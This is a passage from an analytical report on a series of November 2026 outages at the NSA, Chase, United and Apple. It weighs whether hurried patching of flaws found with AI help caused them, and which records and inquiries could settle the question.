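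By Friday the agency was telling staff in a recorded message that it was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions". The exceptions were sites under "Code Orange", which opened late for non-essential employees. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported that the disruption lasted three days and also interrupted work at NSA Georgia, which focuses on the Middle East. Unnamed sources said that intelligence operations there continued and that the agency could still support President Trump's trip to Asia.

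### What PHP2Shell was

PHP is a programming language used on web servers. When somebody opens a page, a PHP program may look up the information and assemble the page before the server sends it. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell* that 70 percent of the world's websites use PHP, including those built with WordPress, and that Wikipedia's software does too.

Classified networks also have web pages. US intelligence agencies have run an internal encyclopedia, Intellipedia, on Wikipedia's software since the mid-2000s. That software is written in PHP, so PHP on NSANet would not be surprising. The NSA has not said where it uses the language.

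Researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif found the PHP2Shell flaws with AI help. They disclosed them on 21 October, and PHP's developers released a patch the same day. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, even websites with carefully written code were at risk. An attacker could potentially read data from a server's memory, or take control of the server without logging in.

OpenAI called PHP2Shell "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found it before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI sells AI models, so it had a reason to emphasize both the danger and AI's contribution. But the NSA also took the flaws seriously enough to issue an advisory that day. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* reports that researchers also credited AI, and the third link requires only that AI helped.

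AI probably made a real difference to the timing. Tzadik and colleagues found that at least one of the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5.4, released in 2012. People had 14 years to find and report it, so it would have been quite a coincidence if somebody had done so without AI in the same autumn.

The NSA's advisory urged organizations to install the patch. In *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*, Jacobson (2026) described governments and organizations around the world "scrambling" to do so from 21 October. Given its own advice, the NSA was presumably patching its systems too.

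### Maintenance, a patch, or both

On 17 November the NSA said it had experienced "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that "mission-critical capabilities remain fully operational". It mentioned neither PHP nor a patch. In *NSA Down*, a US official gave Skinner and Miller a nearly identical statement.

Clayton was more specific on Fox Business that day. He said that the patching that followed the PHP vulnerability had "caused some of these systems to not come back up" as expected. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) summarized him as saying that security patches had caused outages, "including at the NSA". He also said that some systems had failed to hand off work to others, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026).

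Both accounts could easily be true. An engineer might schedule a PHP update on a group of servers for Monday night, restart them, and find early on Tuesday that several will not start. The NSA could honestly call that scheduled routine maintenance, and Clayton could honestly blame the patch.

The accounts would conflict if the NSA had ordered the patch as an emergency at a few hours' notice, because the work would then have been neither scheduled nor routine. They would also conflict if the maintenance had nothing to do with PHP. For example, if the agency had patched PHP successfully in October and was replacing storage equipment when the network failed on 17 November, Clayton would have been wrong.

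Both accounts could also be partly right. A PHP patch installed in October could have left a latent defect, which unrelated maintenance then triggered in November. One of Matishak's sources said on 17 November that NSANet had been unstable "for weeks". That is too vague to show whether the trouble started just after the first PHP patches, which would support this explanation, or earlier, which would mean the network had a problem that PHP2Shell can't explain.

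### How far to trust Clayton

Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and could ask the NSA's leaders directly what had gone wrong. If he had only wanted to calm the public, he could have repeated the word "maintenance". Instead he named PHP, which invited people to ask why the NSA had trouble with a patch it had urged everyone else to install. Officials have little reason to invent such an embarrassing detail.

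But Clayton was speaking on television, without documents, about a classified system that no outsider could inspect. He is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he was almost certainly passing on what others had told him. He was also speaking on the first day of the failure, and both Microsoft and the FAA revised their early explanations after engineers investigated further.

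How much he was claiming is also not entirely clear. "Some of these systems" could mean systems in general. In ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), he describes institutions patching and upgrading wherever people had found vulnerabilities, with the NSA as one example. Someone who knew that PHP patches had caused trouble that month, and that the NSA had been patching, might have connected the two a little too quickly.

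Later reporting makes this less likely. On 18 November a source told Matishak that Clayton's comments about PHP were correct. The source also knew that logins put the most strain on the network and that the agency kept changing its arrival times, which suggests inside knowledge. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the PHP explanation to "multiple sources" as well as to Clayton. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA's highly classified internal communications network shuts down* has a separate headline for sharing on X, which credits The Wall Street Journal with linking the failure to a software update. By 20 November Matishak was stating without attribution that patches to a programming language had caused the crash.

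At least two newsrooms had their own sources, so these reports are stronger evidence than a single newspaper story repeated by other outlets. But the sources may all have heard the same explanation from the same NSA engineers, in which case any mistake in the engineers' first diagnosis would have carried over into all the reports.

Nobody appears to have corrected or denied Clayton's account by early December. At the House hearing he spoke more vaguely of "maintenance and technical changes", but he was describing all the outages and did not withdraw what he had said about PHP. The NSA's list of news releases (NSA, 2026) shows nothing more about the failure between its statement of 17 November and a joint statement on cryptography on 2 December. This silence is weak evidence either way, because the agency rarely discusses its networks and would be reluctant to contradict the director of national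 intelligence in public.

### The PHP patch and the four links

The first link holds, since the NSA and Clayton both described a failure during or after work on the agency's systems.

The second link, that the work was a security patch, is probably true. The evidence comes from Clayton and unnamed sources, and no published record confirms it, but it is far more than anyone has offered for the July update at Microsoft or the new equipment at the FAA.

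The third link probably holds too. In the remarks quoted, Clayton mentioned a PHP vulnerability but did not name PHP2Shell, and Matishak wrote on 18 November that it was unknown whether the vulnerability was "AI-derived or human-driven". AI's part in finding PHP2Shell is well documented, so that doubt can only be about which flaw the NSA was patching. PHP2Shell is by far the most likely candidate, given the NSA's own advisory. Even if another flaw prompted the work, a server that the NSA fully updated in November would have received the PHP2Shell fix, because a new release of PHP normally includes earlier fixes.

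The fourth link is much harder to judge. The network failed 27 days after the disclosure, which does not look like panic. A 2019 CISA directive gave civilian agencies 15 days to repair critical flaws in internet-connected systems. The directive did not apply to the NSA, and NSANet is separate from the public internet, so an attacker would first have needed a way in. A sensible agency would patch its public websites in October and leave the internal network for a planned date in November. If the NSA did that, its words "scheduled" and "routine" were accurate. The outage would then resemble the failure of the supermarket's card readers, where an AI tool had found the flaw but nobody had rushed the repair.

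However, the 27 days between the disclosure and the failure don't rule out a rushed patch, because nobody has said when the NSA installed it or how long the agency tested it. Its engineers could have spent 25 days on other systems and two on NSANet. Or they could have patched NSANet hastily in the first days of October's scramble, which could explain the reported weeks of instability.

Whether four weeks is enough also depends on the age of the software. PHP's developers usually stop issuing fixes for a version after about four years. An organization running an older version may have to upgrade to be safe, which may break programs written for the old one. Four weeks is plenty for testing a small patch on a few modern servers, but very little for moving a decade's worth of internal applications to a new version. There is no public evidence that NSANet was running old versions of PHP. Systems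 that "do not come back up" would be consistent with that problem, but also with many others.

The patch could also have caused trouble if too many servers restarted at about the same time. PHP2Shell affected every version released in the previous decade, so an organization had to patch all of its PHP servers and probably restart many of them. Too many restarts in one night would match Clayton's remark about failed handoffs, but so would a single badly configured backup.

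The only direct evidence that the NSA rushed is The Washington Sun's anonymous account of what NSA officials told members of Congress, and the agency's public description of the work suggests that it didn't, so the fourth link remains unknown. AI is probably the reason the NSA had a serious PHP flaw to patch that autumn, but that doesn't show whether the agency broke its network by hurrying or by making a mistake it would have made at any speed.

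The NSA's systems have failed before without AI-found flaws. Its public website went down in 2013, and officials blamed a scheduled update. In January 2000, a much worse failure stopped the agency from processing the intelligence it had collected. Matishak recalls that this failure was eventually attributed to a software anomaly and infrastructure problems, and that the agency reportedly spent $1.5 million restoring its systems.

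The failure in 2000 also led to an internal report of a kind the public doesn't have for 2026. NSA's *Q5 Preliminary Assessment of the Network Outage* (2000) discusses root causes and lessons in 11 pages and is dated only a week after the outage ended. The agency later declassified it with some passages removed. NSA staff may well have written a similar report in November 2026, including the date of the patch and the tests that preceded it, but outsiders could wait years to read it.

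## JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple, 16 and 17 November

JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple each explained their failures in a few sentences at most, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the phrases "software bug", "technology issue" and "internal update". By contrast, Microsoft and the FAA eventually gave enough detail for outsiders to test the AI-patching explanation, and a senior official named the software that the NSA had been repairing.

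### Chase's software bug

On Monday, 16 November, Chase customers had trouble with payments, transfers and account balances. *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026) reported that complaints on Downdetector peaked at nearly 5,000 around 2 p.m. Eastern time. Of the complaints, 52 percent were about balances and transactions, 21 percent about logging in on the web and 17 percent about transfers. Some customers wrote on social media that they could not use their cards at cash machines or finish transactions in branches.

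The bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems". "On-premise" means the equipment was on the bank's own sites, not rented from a cloud company. Hardware such as storage devices and network switches runs its own software, and a bug in one device can slow down every application that depends on it.

Chase said that customers still had access to their accounts and money, and that it was trying to fix the problem by the end of the day. At about 5 p.m., Dina was still reporting that Chase aimed to fix it that day, so the problem probably lasted at least three hours. If some customers really could not log in or use their cards, Chase's statement about access was too broad, although it may have been true for most.

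Chase did not identify the system or say who had written the software, how long the bug had been there or what made it cause trouble that Monday. Kuo includes "a software release" in a list of official explanations for the week's outages, apparently referring to Chase's explanation. A release would be a change, which is what the first link requires, but the bank mentioned only a bug in its statement.

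### Whether the other banks failed too

Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist reported problems the same day. Those banks might have had their own failures, Chase's failure might have affected them through shared payment systems, or the news might have prompted worried customers to check their accounts and report any problem they found.

Early coverage suggested that systems had failed at several banks. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News first appeared shortly before 2 p.m., and its web address still describes customers at "some of the nation's largest banks" having trouble with their accounts. The headline is now *Technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online delays for other major banks* (Scripps News, 2026).

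The banks' own descriptions of the outage support the later headline. According to Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026), the Associated Press found that the trouble centered on Chase customers and on people at other banks trying to do business with Chase. Bank of America and Citigroup had no problems with their own services. U.S. Bank said its systems were "not directly impacted", but that customers using Zelle to pay people at other banks might see delays.

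Zelle is a payment network owned by a group of banks. Suppose a U.S. Bank customer uses it to send money to a friend at Chase. U.S. Bank and Zelle both work normally, but Chase's computers are slow to confirm the payment. The sender sees "pending" in the U.S. Bank app and reports a problem with U.S. Bank or Zelle. Dina reports that customers did complain about Zelle, whose owners said the network was working.

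Delayed payments do not explain everything. Kuo describes the trouble at all five banks as problems with getting into accounts, and a slow computer at Chase should not stop anyone from logging in to an account at Truist. Some people may have said "can't access my account" when they meant that their money had not arrived. Others may have had an unrelated problem that they would have ignored on a quieter day. One of the banks may also have had a small, separate failure.

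Bank of America and U.S. Bank probably did not have separate failures. There is less evidence on Wells Fargo and Truist, mostly from the Associated Press's general finding, but nothing points to a separate failure at either. The most likely explanation is a single failure at Chase that delayed payments at other banks, plus an unknown number of complaints from worried customers. A breakdown of the complaints at the other banks would help test this, since delayed payments should produce complaints about transfers, while a failure at Truist itself would probably produce many about logging in.

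### What Downdetector counts

Downdetector compares the number of complaints about a service with what is normal for that time of day. It does not test whether a bank's computers are working. A sudden rise in complaints usually means that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whose equipment is at fault, and the people complaining often have no way to know.

Suppose 10 million people try to log in to a bank whose systems are working on a Monday, and one in 1,000 fails for a personal reason, such as a forgotten password or a weak phone signal. On a normal Monday, one in 1,000 of those 10,000 people might report it, which gives Downdetector ten reports. If the news is full of bank failures, perhaps one in 50 reports it, and the count rises to 200, a twentyfold increase even though nothing at the bank has broken.

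Dina's figure of nearly 5,000 for Chase is a peak, the number of reports in a short interval. Gioino's figure of about 90,000 is far too large to be a peak and is presumably a total. The two are compatible. If Downdetector counted in 15-minute blocks, an average of 2,800 reports in each of the 32 blocks in eight hours would add up to about 90,000. Neither figure measures how many customers had trouble, because most people never file a report and some file several.

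During Apple's outage the next day, user complaints differed from the company's own records. Downdetector received about 2,300 US reports about Apple Pay at around 12:20 p.m. Eastern, more than the peak of about 1,800 for iCloud, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Says Internal Update Disrupted App Store, iCloud Services* (2026). But Apple's status page did not list an Apple Pay outage when checked in the early afternoon. Customers who could not sign in may have blamed the payment service. Or Apple Pay may have failed and Apple may have been slow to admit it, since Apple controls its status page and added several other services only later.

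Downdetector's data therefore supports Chase's admission that it had a serious problem, but it is poor evidence that five banks failed separately. Counting Bank of America or Truist as another outage that day probably means counting Chase's bug twice.

### Chase's public statement and the private briefings

Chase publicly blamed a software bug, while The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives had privately blamed patches meant to fix flaws that AI had found. Both explanations could be accurate, because a security patch can contain a bug or expose an old one when the machine restarts.

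The bank's denials fit this account less well. Its statement on X said there was "no evidence this is cyber-related", and its spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, said "it is not cyber-related". A failed security patch is related to cybersecurity in an obvious sense, but most people asking the bank that afternoon wanted to know whether hackers had got in, and Evangelisti was probably answering that question. The bank may also have learned more overnight, before the Sun's story appeared the next day.

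Chase said this was "not a systemic issue". In banking, a systemic problem is one that threatens other banks or the financial system as a whole, so Chase meant that other banks' computers were sound. It did not deny that it was under the same pressure to patch quickly as the rest of the industry.

The private account may be about Chase in particular. According to Kuo's summary of the Sun's story, the executives told lawmakers that "their outages" came from such repairs. If that wording is exact, JPMorgan is the obvious candidate, because it is the only large bank known to have had an outage of its own that day. But Kuo was summarizing another outlet's report in a newsletter and may have used "their" loosely.

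Both explanations can be true, mainly because "software bug" is vague. It could mean a rushed patch, a routine update or a mistake that nobody had touched for ten years. Banks also process payments left over from the weekend on Mondays, and the extra load could expose an old bug without any change to the software. From the public statement alone, all four links are unknown for Chase. The case for a rushed patch there depends almost entirely on the Sun's unnamed sources.

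### United's missing weights

Later that Monday, United Airlines had to delay departing flights. Its pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, described a "systemwide operational outage" in a memo obtained by ABC News (*United Airlines briefly has 'systemwide' disruption to departing flights*, 2026). The outage affected pilots' applications, including those crews use for messages, and left United unable to give departing flights their final weights.

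Pilots need a plane's final weight, including fuel, baggage, cargo and passengers, to check that it can take off safely from a particular runway in that day's weather. Crews also use the figure to set up the autopilot. Pilots once calculated it with pencil and paper, but Funk (2026), in *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights*, explains that computers now calculate it and load it into the plane. A computer failure on the ground can therefore keep a working plane at the gate. Flights already in the air had their figures and continued. United Express, the airline's regional network, also kept flying.

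Funk reports that United fixed the problem about an hour and 40 minutes after pilots first mentioned it to air traffic controllers. Deutscher's figure of 30 minutes could also be right if the applications came back quickly but the airline needed longer to send out the missing weights and get planes moving.

The number of flights affected is also uncertain. Deutscher puts it at fewer than 150. The tracking website FlightAware listed 645 delays and 25 cancellations for United at 6:50 p.m., according to EconoTimes' *United Says Technology Issue Delaying Departures Has Been Resolved* (2026), but those totals cover every cause. Airlines were still recovering from Friday's ground stop, and ABC News counted more than 5,000 delayed flights across the country that day, so most of United's delays could easily have been unrelated to its computers.

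United called the failure a "technology issue" and said there was no indication that it was "cybersecurity-related". It didn't name the system or the fault, and it appears to have published no fuller explanation by early December. "Technology issue" is even less informative than Chase's "software bug", because it could also describe a hardware problem such as a broken cable or an overheated server.

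So all four links are unknown for United, and no official or unnamed source is known to have singled out the airline as a case of failed patching. United is on the list of suspicious outages almost entirely because of when its outage happened.

Some evidence supports an ordinary cause. In August 2025 United held planes at major US airports for hours, delaying more than 1,000 flights, after its Unimatic system failed. Unimatic supplies flight information to other programs, including those that calculate weight and balance. The Associated Press asked whether Unimatic had failed again in November, and United said it had no further information. Steve Arroyo, an aviation safety expert who used to fly for United, told Funk that he had seen problems with the weight system before. This shows that United's systems could fail in this way before the autumn's rush of AI-found flaws, but a security patch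 could still have caused the November failure.

The ground stop might even have contributed to United's failure. Reassigning thousands of passengers and moving crews who are in the wrong cities puts unusual demands on an airline's computers for days. Nobody has reported that this happened at United. If it did, the FAA's failure and United's would be connected without AI or patching playing any part.

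### Apple's internal update

On Tuesday, 17 November, Apple's status page reported sign-in problems for "all users" of iCloud and problems with the App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare. Technopolis News' *iCloud, App Store and Apple Music go down* (2026) reports that Apple later added iCloud Mail, the web version of iCloud and several services for schools and business customers to the list. Some people could not activate new iPhones. EconoTimes reports that staff at Apple stores in New York and Chicago could not complete sales or schedule appointments.

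A single fault in Apple's sign-in system could have produced most of these complaints, because a person who can't sign in to an Apple account may also be unable to buy an app, open a mailbox or set up a phone. Apple has not said whether this happened.

Complaints about Apple's services were rising before noon Eastern, and Apple said that all its services were running again at about 5:46 p.m., according to Status Is Down's *Apple restores services after internal update disrupts App Store and iCloud access* (2026). Those times put the outage at nearly six hours or more, while Kanchwala's *Apple Outage* puts it at nearly four. Services recovered at different times, with iCloud sign-in back by 4:45 p.m. while two services for organizations still had problems.

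Apple told Bloomberg that "an internal update caused some outages this morning" and denied there had been a cyberattack. Its explanation is more useful than Chase's or United's because it confirms the first link, that a change caused the failure. But Apple did not say what the update changed, how engineers had tested it or which component failed.

It could have been a security patch, a new feature, a settings change or extra capacity before the Christmas shopping season. Apple's security release notes for that week would probably not settle the question, because they mainly describe software that customers install on their own devices. The company can fix a flaw in its own servers without mentioning it there.

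The Java vulnerability that researchers had found with AI help is a possible third link, but the timing is very tight. It became public on the day of Apple's outage, and Apple's services were already failing before noon in New York, or 9 a.m. at its headquarters in California. A Java patch could have caused the outage only if Apple installed it within hours of the announcement or received it in advance, and no source reports either. PHP2Shell fits the timing better, since Apple would have had nearly four weeks to patch it, but nobody has linked that flaw to Apple's update.

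The reference to "all users" is a small hint of haste. Companies often send an update to a few servers first and wait, as Microsoft did over several weeks in July, so that a mistake affects only some customers. An update that disrupts sign-in for everyone may have skipped that step. But Status Is Down points out that Apple's records do not mean every customer lost access, and even an update sent to a few servers can affect everyone if all customers depend on them. The second, third and fourth links remain unknown.

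### Clayton's remark and early access to AI

On the day of Apple's failure, Clayton said in an interview that officials had "looked very closely" at the other outages of the previous week. According to Deutscher, Clayton attributed the disruptions to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before.

If Clayton meant every outage, he was saying that the second link also held for Chase and United, and perhaps for Apple. He may have known things that the companies had not published. However, he described looking closely for cyberattacks, not for the reason behind each update. In his account of the NSA he named a programming language, but in this remark he named no company or patch. The remark makes failed patches at these companies somewhat more likely, but it is too general to establish that any occurred.

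Kuo points out that in April Anthropic gave a few companies early access to a powerful model for finding bugs, and that three of them, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, later had outages. This makes the third link more plausible for Chase and Apple, because both could have been using AI to find flaws in their own software for seven months. That would also explain why no public record of such flaws exists.

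But the overlap is less surprising given that Anthropic chose large companies whose software many people depend on, and outages at such companies make national news. Google and Amazon also had early access, and neither is among the six. Chase and Apple had also had seven months to repair what the model found, so they may have had less reason to hurry in November than companies that started later.

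## Which records would show whether AI-driven patching was to blame

Records that probably already exist could confirm or rule out most of the links that remain unknown. Large organizations record who changed what on their systems and when, if only so that they can undo the changes. But most of these records belong to the organizations whose systems failed or to their contractors, and outsiders have seen very few of them.

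### What each link needs

For the first link, the best record is a change log, which lists each change, the machines it reached and when it reached them. An investigator would compare those times with the first errors. If the errors began an hour before the change, the change did not start the failure. The log also has to go back far enough, since a search limited to the previous week would have missed Microsoft's July update. It would also have missed an L3Harris technician's earlier failed attempt to install the new device at the FAA's El Dorado site in October, reported in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026).

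For the second link, an investigator needs the flaw's identifier. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have a number in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, and engineers normally cite it on the ticket they file to get a security patch approved. A ticket that mentions only a fiber line or extra capacity would break the link. At the FAA, the ticket could also clear up a small difference between accounts. Most describe a planned upgrade, but *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) describes a contractor trying to solve a network problem. Neither is a security patch, though people are more likely to hurry a repair than an upgrade.

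Records of how engineers fixed a failure can also help. Microsoft ended its outage by returning the gateways' code to its earlier behavior. If the July update had closed a security hole, that step could have reopened it, and Microsoft would have needed another fix soon afterwards. The company's change log would show whether one followed.

The third link depends on who or what found the flaw. Public notices often include a credit line, and the CVE format lets a software maker credit a tool as well as a person. Credits are optional, so a missing one doesn't rule out AI. If a bank found a flaw in its own software, the equivalent record is the AI tool's report. The report's date matters because a scanner may have found a flaw in 2026 that an engineer had already reported in 2024, which would not count as an AI discovery.

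The fourth link is the hardest to document because a patch is rushed only in comparison with the organization's normal practice. An investigator would have to compare the patch's testing, approvals and waiting time with those of earlier patches. The word "urgent" on a ticket is not enough, because the label can be wrong. Hochstein (2026), in *Verizon outage report predictions*, quotes an independent review of a September 2025 failure at the Australian phone company Optus that blocked emergency calls. The reviewers concluded that somebody had mistakenly classified a firewall upgrade as urgent, although it belonged to a six-month program and 15 of the 18 upgrades were already complete.

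Missing tests don't prove haste either. After an AT&T outage in February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission found inadequate laboratory testing and a lack of peer review, among other faults. At the Canadian company Rogers in 2022, the risk rating of a seven-phase upgrade fell from high to low because the earlier phases had gone well. The cause there was complacency, but a log of skipped tests would look much the same if the engineers had been in a hurry. So an investigator also needs evidence of why tests were skipped, such as a message in which a manager shortens testing because AI tools have found so many flaws that the patches can't wait.

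The Optus, AT&T and Rogers findings all became public, so detailed accounts like these are possible but not guaranteed. Hochstein could find no explanation of Verizon's September 2024 outage from either the company or the commission.

### Who holds the records

| Organization | Most useful missing record | Who holds it | How outsiders might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The purpose of the July update and of the November maintenance | Microsoft | A fuller company report |
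| FAA | Network logs and the work order for El Dorado | L3Harris and the FAA | An inspector general's report |
| JPMorgan Chase | What introduced or exposed the bug | The bank and perhaps a supplier | A company statement or a congressional inquiry |
| United | Which system failed, and whether anyone had changed it | United | A company statement or a congressional inquiry |
| NSA | When the agency installed the PHP patch and how it tested it | The NSA | Declassification, possibly years later |
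| Apple | What the internal update changed | Apple | A company statement or a congressional inquiry |

Microsoft has published the most, and it could settle the second link in its case by publishing two more sentences. Its final report is 15 pages long, according to 365Fanatic, which offers a copy to anyone without access to Microsoft's customer portal.

Banks may have to report an outage to federal bank regulators even when no attack caused it. A 2021 rule gave banks 36 hours to report a serious computer incident, and the regulators' examples included a failed upgrade that caused widespread outages. But regulators treat these notices as confidential, and a notice written within 36 hours may contain little more than the bank told its customers.

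The government says it lacks the evidence in the FAA case. Transportation Secretary Duffy told senators on 2 December, "I can't get the logs because they own it", referring to L3Harris. The company disputed his claim that it had not provided network test logs, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). FAA Administrator Bedford said the agency had been unable to interview the technician. If L3Harris owns the logs, the public may not be able to get them either, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and generally not a private company's own files.

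The NSA's records are the least accessible. The congressional intelligence committees can see classified reviews, so Senator Warner may learn the date of the PHP patch long before the public. He could then say whether the patch was rushed, but the public couldn't check his claim.

### The inquiries under way

The most promising inquiry concerns an outage that AI-driven patching almost certainly did not cause. Shortly after Duffy testified, his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. According to ABC News, Duffy's memo cited possible problems with the company's pre-installation testing, installation and network monitoring, along with "potential misrepresentations". L3Harris welcomed the investigation. Two days earlier, the company had described "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification" of the network's equipment, a claim the inspector general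 can now check.

Inspectors general can subpoena documents from contractors, so L3Harris may have to hand over the logs. Hanson recalls that after a 2009 FAA outage delayed 820 flights, the department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, L3Harris's predecessor. CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* reports that auditors had also warned for years about delayed, non-competitive contracts and repeated technology failures. Those audits are useful because they were written before the ground stop and could not have been influenced by it.

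The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could compare several agencies, and it examines individual incidents. In October, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that GAO would look into a breach at the Department of Homeland Security. GAO does not appear to have announced a review of the November outages, and it can struggle to get records. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another review, of six agencies, in which GAO could not establish how much access the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had to their systems. Agencies had withheld records, and two had challenged GAO's authority.

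No federal agency had published an account of the outages as a group when Hanson (2026) wrote *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. The Cyber Safety Review Board was the obvious body to write one, but the administration had dismissed its members in January 2025. Its charter covered events that harmed the availability of important systems, whether or not hackers were responsible, but its three completed reviews all concerned attacks or a security flaw. It also could not compel anyone to cooperate.

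Two bills would create a successor. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November, the day of the NSA and Apple outages. It would set up an investigations board within CISA (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September, would create a separate board with subpoena power. Both bills lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. Senator Josh Hawley also called for Congress to be briefed on the outages, which would be quicker (Saul, *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers*, 2026).

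None of these inquiries appears to have a public deadline. The FAA's investigation has produced only preliminary findings, and at the end of November its web page on the ground stop still listed the root cause as under investigation.

### How to weigh statements in the meantime

Until the records become available, readers can assess a statement by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement being made if AI-driven patching was to blame, divided by the probability of it being made if patching was not to blame. Multiplying the earlier odds that patching was to blame by this ratio gives the new odds. A statement that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

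Suppose an insurance company's website fails in November 2026. Before hearing any explanation, a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI-driven patching was to blame, or odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers here are invented. Each row of the table starts again from 20 percent.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AI-driven patching was to blame | Chance if it was not | Ratio | New probability |
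|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A software update failed" | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| "The defect dates from July" | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 5% |
| "The patch was for PHP" | 20% | 4% | 5 | 56% |
| Unnamed insiders blame rushed patches | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| "AI was not involved", before anyone knows the cause | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 16% |

For the first row, 0.25 × 1.2 gives odds of 0.3, and 0.3 ÷ 1.3 is about 23 percent. The statement barely changes the probability because failed updates are common under either explanation. Hochstein noticed in January that the last four major telecom outages he had read about all involved planned maintenance. All four happened before the autumn's rush of flaws found by AI.

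A July defect is much more informative, since few of the patches in an autumn rush would have been installed in July. The PHP statement suggests that AI-driven patching was to blame, because so many organizations were repairing AI-found flaws in PHP that autumn. But it isn't conclusive, since the 4 percent includes organizations that installed the patch on their usual schedule and broke something anyway.

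For unnamed insiders and officials, it also matters whether the speaker was in a position to know and whether he or she would have said the same thing regardless. The Washington Sun's sources were close to the conversations with Congress but not necessarily to the broken machines. Arcand (2026), in *Duffy Provides Update on Investigation Into FAA Ground Stop*, reports that on 17 November Duffy ruled out an AI hack while the cause was still under investigation.

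Grech (2026), in the blog post *Six Days in November*, objects that "You cannot rule something out before you know what happened". That is too strict, since Duffy could rule out the planning tool SMART if it had no connection to the equipment that failed. But it is a good objection to an early denial of the AI-patching explanation, because nobody can know why an engineer made the change that mattered before identifying that change.

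Grech also cites a Fortune report in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed the email outage on a rush to patch AI-discovered vulnerabilities. If Nadella said this about the outage itself, it is important evidence, because he could ask the engineers and had little to gain from contradicting his company. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive, had written that the failure was not "an issue caused by AI tooling", but that doesn't rule out such patches as a cause.

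Microsoft's final report, published two days after the Fortune article, still blamed the July defect. That is easiest to reconcile with Nadella's reported remark if the "planned maintenance" of 11 November was security patching. According to Grech, who does not give the date, Nadella also said that Microsoft had applied at least three critical patches in one day. But people retelling a general remark about the pressure to patch could have turned it into an explanation of one outage. Nadella's exact words would help settle the question, though the maintenance tickets for 11 November would be better evidence.

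Three articles that rely on the same unnamed insiders count as one piece of evidence. In the invented example, multiplying the odds by 3 for each article, rather than once, would give a probability of 87 percent instead of 43 percent.

### Comparing failures across time and organizations

To tell whether AI-driven patching was making failures more common, researchers would need to know how many changes organizations made and how many of those changes failed, both before and after the surge in flaws found by AI. Even complete records for the six outages would not be enough to show this.

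The number of failures alone could be misleading. Suppose a bank installed 1,000 security patches in the spring and 10 caused failures, then installed 4,000 in the autumn and 80 did. Failures rose eightfold, but even at the spring's failure rate, the autumn patches would have caused 40. Only the doubling of the failure rate, from 1 to 2 percent, suggests that the bank was patching less carefully.

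If the bank's other changes also failed twice as often, something broader was probably wrong, such as ageing equipment or the loss of experienced staff. Grech, who favors the AI explanation, mentions that Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts in 2026. If only the security patches failed more often, haste would be a better explanation, though the autumn's patches might also have been harder to install.

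The share of outages that involve a change is a poor measure. If Hochstein's four telecom outages are typical, that share was already close to 100 percent and could hardly rise. Four outages that one blogger happened to read about are a very small sample, but they show why researchers should count failures per change instead.

Comparing organizations would test more directly whether haste caused outages. Thousands of them installed the same PHP patch in October and November. If those that installed it within two days had more outages than those that waited three weeks, speed probably mattered. If both groups had outages equally often, the trouble at the NSA would look more like a problem with its own systems. The groups would have to be otherwise similar, since a company that patches within two days may also have better engineers or more machines exposed to the internet.

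Researchers could also study Anthropic's program that uses AI to find flaws, which grew by about 150 organizations in June, according to Grech. They could compare each member's failures before and after it joined, and then compare the change with that at similar companies outside the program. Grech hypothesizes that the same AI tools sent a flood of changes into many organizations at once. If so, failures should have risen more among members than at the other companies.

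A list of outages alone leaves out organizations that patched heavily and did not fail. Grech reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that AI tools had found, yet the bank said its services had no problems on the day Chase's failed. One bank can't prove that heavy patching is safe, especially one that could afford so many extra people.

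The 2026 figures cited in the dispute mostly measure pressure to patch. Grech writes that Microsoft shipped more patches in 2026 than in the previous two years combined. He also cites a figure from the investment firm Bridgewater that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation fell from about a month to 11 days. Neither figure measures how often patches failed. Ookla's count of major outages is closer to what researchers need, but it covers only 30 days and doesn't separate failures by cause.

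### Why the total depends on a definition

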